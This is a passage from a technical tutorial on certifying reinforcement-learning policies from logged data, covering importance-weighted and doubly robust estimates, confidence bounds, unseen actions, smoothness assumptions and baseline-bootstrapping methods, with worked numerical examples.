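Ĵ(π) + (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ)/μ(aᵢ)] [yᵢ − Ĵ(aᵢ)].

If μ covers π, the expected value of the correction is J(π) − Ĵ(π), so the estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogate is. A good surrogate leaves only small errors to reweight.

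The table gives 95 per cent lower limits for two policies. One always chooses B. The other chooses B nine times in ten and C otherwise, so its weight is 3.1 on records of B and 10 on records of C.

| Method | Always B | B 90 per cent, C 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| Hoeffding | 0.467 | 0.173 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.458 | 0.366 |
| Empirical Bernstein, clipped at B's weight | 0.458 | 0.418 |
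| Empirical Bernstein, doubly robust | 0.492 | 0.375 |
| Normal approximation | 0.532 | 0.495 |
| Normal approximation, doubly robust | 0.553 | 0.500 |

For B alone, the empirical Bernstein limit is slightly worse than Hoeffding's because of its second term. For the mixed policy, it is more than twice as high as Hoeffding's because only ten records have the weight of 10. The doubly robust estimate helps at B because the surrogate is accurate there. For a policy that always chooses C, the surrogate's error raises the standard error from 0.14 to 0.25.

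Combining the doubly robust estimate with a normal approximation can lead the analyst to certify far too high a value. With only 100 fresh records, there is a 37 per cent chance that none is a C. The plain weighted estimate for C is then zero, which is harmless as a lower limit. But the doubly robust estimate is 0.90 with an estimated standard error of zero, so the analyst would certify 0.90 for a policy worth 0.20. The empirical Bernstein limit avoids this error because its second term, 8.7, makes the limit vacuous.

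PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") are useful when the analyst uses the same records to select among many policies and to certify the result. Before seeing the records, the analyst fixes prior weights, P, over the candidate policies. After seeing the records, the analyst chooses new weights, Q, and the final policy draws a candidate from Q and follows it.

To derive the bound, write W(π) for the weighted estimate and let t be a positive number fixed in advance. For any one candidate, the expected value of exp(t[W(π) − J(π)]) is at most exp(t²R²/(8n)), where R now limits the weights of all the candidates. The same is true of its average under P, so by Markov's inequality that average exceeds exp(t²R²/(8n))/δ with probability at most δ. The KL inequality used earlier to move from μ to π also moves from P to Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q therefore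 satisfies

J(Q) ≥ W(Q) − [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/t − tR²/(8n),

where J(Q) and W(Q) are averages over the candidates. With the best t, the margin is R√([KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)).

Suppose there are 10,000 candidates with equal prior weights, R is 3.45 and n is 1,000. Putting all the weight on the best candidate gives a margin of 0.27, the same as a union bound. Spreading the weight evenly over the best thousand gives 0.18, compared with 0.13 for a single candidate fixed in advance. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when many candidates are about equally good. It also works for neural networks with continuous parameters, but the certificate then covers a network drawn at random from a distribution, not the single network at its centre.

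### High-confidence policy improvement

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned these limits into a complete procedure:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy, favouring candidates that are likely to pass the test.
3. Compute the candidate's lower limit on the test set.
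4. Return the candidate if the limit reaches a required level. Otherwise report that there is no solution.

The procedure tests a single candidate on data not used to choose it, so with the clipped empirical Bernstein limit, the chance of returning a policy below the required level is at most δ. Thomas and colleagues also tried a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the records to estimate how much the average varies. Both rely on approximations, so their error rates may exceed δ.

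They first compared the three limits on samples from a skewed distribution, allowing a 5 per cent error rate. The empirical Bernstein limit was so conservative that it was never wrong in 100,000 trials at each sample size. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5 per cent, and the t-test's rose towards that level as the samples grew.

This caution increased the amount of data needed in Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. With 50 trajectories, the empirical Bernstein limit never allowed a change of policy in 100 trials, but with 900 it allowed improvements. When the procedure ran repeatedly and collected new data between rounds, the bootstrap could certify improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. Whichever limit was used, less than 0.6 per cent of the policies that passed in Mountain Car should have failed. There were no such errors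 in a small grid world or in a digital marketing task built from a large company's data. These results are good, but the true values in the marketing task came from simulated visits, not from running the new policies on real customers.

Certificates based on weighting whole trajectories are much less useful for long tasks, because the weights grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) compares a lower limit based on clipped weights with one that assumes a smooth value function. On a relative scale, the smoothness-based limit rose from −0.13 to 0.85 as the sample grew, while the clipped limit stayed just below zero. According to the paper, a tight clipped limit may require ten million trajectories.

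The procedure is still used to decide when to replace a policy. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adopts a new driving policy only if the new policy's lower bootstrap limit exceeds the current policy's estimated value. Both are calculated from the same test data, but only the limit allows for sampling error. If the current policy's estimate is too low by chance, a worse policy may replace it. A lower limit on the difference between the two policies' values, like the one calculated above for B, would avoid this problem.

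### Actions the data never contain

Importance weighting fails if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took. Suppose a policy chooses B nine times in ten and an untried action D otherwise. If unlimited records show that B is worth 0.60, the policy's value is

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × J(D) = 0.54 + 0.1 × J(D).

We know only that J(D) lies between 0 and 1, so the policy's value lies between 0.54 and 0.64. The records would be the same whether D were worth 0 or 1, so no method can rule out either end, and the interval stays 0.10 wide however many records there are. In general, its width is the probability that the policy takes an unseen action multiplied by the range of possible values. The certificate has to use the lower end, 0.54, less an allowance for sampling error.

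*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the weighted estimate can be badly misleading in this situation. Unseen actions contribute nothing to the average, so the estimate treats their value as zero. If values lie between 0 and 1, zero is the worst case and the estimate of 0.54 is safe. If the analyst subtracts 1 from every outcome, values lie between −1 and 0, and zero becomes the best case. The estimate is then −0.36, or 0.64 on the original scale, so merely shifting the scale has moved it from the bottom of the interval to the top.

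Omitting unseen actions from the weighted estimate can also lead a search to choose a very bad policy. Suppose values lie between −1 and 0, and one policy has a true value of −0.1. Another has a true value of −0.7 and gives 60 per cent of its probability to unseen actions that are all worth −1. The estimate omits their contribution of −0.6, so both policies appear to be worth −0.1, even with unlimited data.

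Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The first removes unseen actions from the policy and rescales the other probabilities, which turns the policy in the example into one that always chooses B. The second fills in values for unseen actions, using either the lowest possible value or a regression's prediction. The third limits the total probability a policy can give to unseen actions. A limit of 5 per cent would halve the width of the interval in the example.

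Doubly robust estimates belong with the regression methods because, for an unseen action, they use the surrogate's prediction without correcting it. If the surrogate values D at 0.90, the doubly robust estimate for the example is 0.63, regardless of D's true value. In experiments on image classification and credit-card data, doubly robust estimates and the limit on unseen actions both worked well. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave the regression fewer input features, the doubly robust results got much worse, but the limit on unseen actions was unaffected because it uses no regression.

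They also prove that the expected average weight and the probability of unseen actions add up to 1. In the example, the average weight is about 0.90, so unseen actions account for the remaining 10 per cent or so. However, proving that this share is small can take a great deal of data. If the rarest recorded action has a probability of 0.01, their theorem requires about 7.4 million records to estimate the share to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. An analyst who has the old policy's probabilities for all actions, not just those it took, can calculate the share directly for the recorded contexts.

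Over many steps, a policy may reach situations that the old policy seldom or never reached. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses a learned model whose predictions under the old policy are within a KL divergence of η bits of an ideal Bayesian predictor's. If total returns lie between 0 and 1, the error in any policy's value is at most

(probability of reaching a branch with a density ratio above c) + √(c η ln 2/2).

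A policy with a 5 per cent chance of reaching such branches has an error of at most 0.11 if c = 10 and η = 0.001. More accurate prediction under the old policy reduces only the second term. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped.

### What smoothness can add

When the data determine only a range for a quantity, economists call it partially identified. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that outcomes change gradually between similar cases. For each action, they assume that the expected outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts, such as patients' characteristics. The lower limit for an unseen context x is then

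max over recorded contexts x′ of [Ĵ(x′) − L × distance(x, x′)],

or the lowest possible value if that is higher. Here Ĵ is a fit to the outcomes in recorded contexts only. The limits for unseen contexts do not tighten one another, because going through one unseen context to reach another is never shorter than going directly from a recorded one. The formula therefore gives the best possible bound under the assumption, and the upper limit works in the same way.

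Suppose doctors have given a treatment to patients with risk scores up to 0.6, and it succeeded half the time at every score. A new policy extends it to patients with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, who make up 10 per cent of all patients and are spread evenly over that range. Without a smoothness assumption, these patients add 0.10 to the width of the interval. Their scores are on average 0.05 from the nearest treated score. If L = 1, the success rate for each patient is known to within 0.05 on average, so the added width is 0.01. If L = 5, the added width is 0.05.

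If the assumption is false, the certificate can be wrong. Suppose the treatment is toxic above a score of 0.6 and never succeeds there. With L = 1, the lower limit uses an average success rate of 0.45 for the new patients, which overstates the policy's value by 0.045. Records from patients with lower scores would not reveal the error, however many there were.

Khan and colleagues also consider monotonicity, the assumption that the outcome moves in only one direction as a variable increases. In the example, assuming that success becomes less likely as risk rises would cap the new patients' success rate at 0.5 but leave the lower limit at zero. Monotonicity supports a certificate only if it implies that the new patients do at least as well as the recorded ones.

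Khan and colleagues tested the intervals on a classification dataset in which they knew the true value of every policy. The table shows how often the interval contained the true value, allowing an error of 0.01.

| Assumed L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No smoothness assumed | 75% | 96% | 99% |

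With L = 1 or 2, the method eventually broke down because the function fitted to the recorded contexts was steeper than the assumption allowed. The interval is then undefined, which alerts the analyst that L is too small. There is no such warning if the true function is steep only where there are no records, so the data cannot confirm that L is large enough.

These intervals make no allowance for sampling error, so they are not confidence intervals. Even in the bottom row, which assumes no smoothness, a quarter of the intervals from 1,000 records missed the true value. Khan and colleagues leave that allowance for future work. An earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues includes it, and its intervals were 40 to 50 per cent wider in Khan and colleagues' comparison. An analyst who needs a certificate should accept the extra width.

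Researchers can seldom check a certificate against real logs, because nobody ran the new policy. One exception is a set of visits to Yahoo!'s front page in May 2009, for which the site chose articles uniformly at random. Khan and colleagues kept only the visits consistent with a more selective policy, then used them to bound the click rates of four broader policies. Between 4 and 17 per cent of the visits involved choices that the selective policy would never have made. With L = 1, the intervals were 74 to 92 per cent narrower than those without a smoothness assumption. Compared with estimates from the complete random data, the fitted model's predictions were too high, while the intervals for larger values of L consistently overlapped with the estimates' confidence intervals. This is encouraging, but the test covered only four similar policies and an hour of traffic.

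Since the data cannot establish L, Khan and colleagues recommend finding the largest L for which the policy still meets its target. One of the four policies was guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5 per cent as long as L was at most 0.5. People who know the application can then judge whether an L that small is plausible.

### Copying the old policy where data are thin

When an action has few records and no smoothness assumption is credible, the new policy can copy the old policy's probability for that action. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) call this method SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. The analyst sets a threshold m. Any action with fewer than m records in a given state keeps its old probability there, and the algorithm may reallocate only the remaining probability.

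With a threshold of 100 and the 1,000 fresh records, C keeps its probability of 0.01. The other 0.99 goes to B, which has a better record than A. The new policy is worth 0.596, compared with 0.526 for the old one. Because both policies choose C equally often, C's value cancels from the difference between them, which is

0.70 × [J(B) − J(A)].

Even an enormous overestimate of C therefore cannot affect the comparison. To guarantee the result whichever of A and B looks better, the analyst needs an upper and a lower limit for each. With 1,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the new policy is at most 0.03 worse than the old one. If the averages stayed the same with 3,000 records, the inequality would show an improvement of at least 0.012.

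For a process with S states and K actions, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the old one by at most

[4V_max/(1 − γ)] √(2 ln(2SK × 2^S/δ)/m) − (predicted improvement).

The predicted improvement comes from a model fitted to the records. The guarantee does not require every action to have m records, because the algorithm changes only the probabilities of those that do. But the guarantee is extremely loose. One of the test problems is a grid with 25 states and four actions, where γ = 0.95 and returns are at most 1. With m = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of the bound is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about 33 million records for each action whose probability changes.

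SPIBB did far better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments 100,000 times and looked at the worst 1 per cent of runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes produced disastrous policies on the grid, even from large datasets, because some actions had been recorded only once or twice. SPIBB matched or beat the old policy except on datasets of ten trajectories with a very low threshold. On randomly generated problems where the old policy was already very good, every competing method was unsafe. When the old policy was bad, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets and other methods did better.

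A variant lets the policy reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but not increase it, so the policy can drop an action that has done badly in a few trials. The variant usually did better than the original and was safer, but it has no guarantee. In the example, it would drop C after two successes in ten trials, although ten trials are not enough to prove that C is worse than B.

The analyst must know the old policy to copy it, and the guarantee is only relative to that policy. The analyst can get a numerical certificate by subtracting the possible shortfall from a lower limit on the old policy's value. With 1,000 records, the limit was 0.487 and the possible shortfall was 0.03, so the certified value is about 0.46. It holds with 90 per cent confidence, because each of the two limits has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

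### Signs of a bad certificate

An analyst given a certificate should first check whether the test data influenced the policy. In a second version of their repeated procedure, Thomas and colleagues reused old test data in later rounds. This gave each test more data, but earlier test results had helped determine which policies were tested next. They argued that the resulting bias was small compared with the safety margin in the empirical Bernstein bound. That is plausible, but the argument is much weaker for the bootstrap, which has little safety margin.

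Each additional test weakens the overall guarantee, even if the candidate fails. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over several rounds. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds. With ten rounds at 5 per cent, the bound is therefore 50 per cent rather than 10 per cent. To keep the overall bound at 5 per cent, each of the ten tests must use 0.5 per cent, which lowers the Hoeffding limit for B from 0.47 to 0.42.

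The weights can reveal other problems. A useful summary is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each record. For the 1,000 fresh records, it is 290 for a policy that always chooses B but only 10 for one that always chooses C. One more success for C would raise its estimate from 0.20 to 0.30. Normal and bootstrap limits are unreliable with so few effective records. An average weight well below 1 is a sign of unseen actions, and one well above 1 may mean the logged probabilities are wrong. For example, if the old policy chose B 32 per cent of the time but the logged probability is 29 per cent, the average weight for B will be about 1.10 and the estimate will be about 10 per cent too high.

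Finally, the environment may have changed since the data were collected. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are then only approximate, and note that advertisers often retrain their policies every day for this reason. The analyst can check for change by comparing the old policy's results in early and recent records. If the value of every action could have fallen by up to 0.05, the certificate should be 0.05 lower. The analyst cannot use old records to detect changes that the new policy itself causes. For example, users may tire of B if a recommender that showed it to 29 per cent of them now shows it to everyone.
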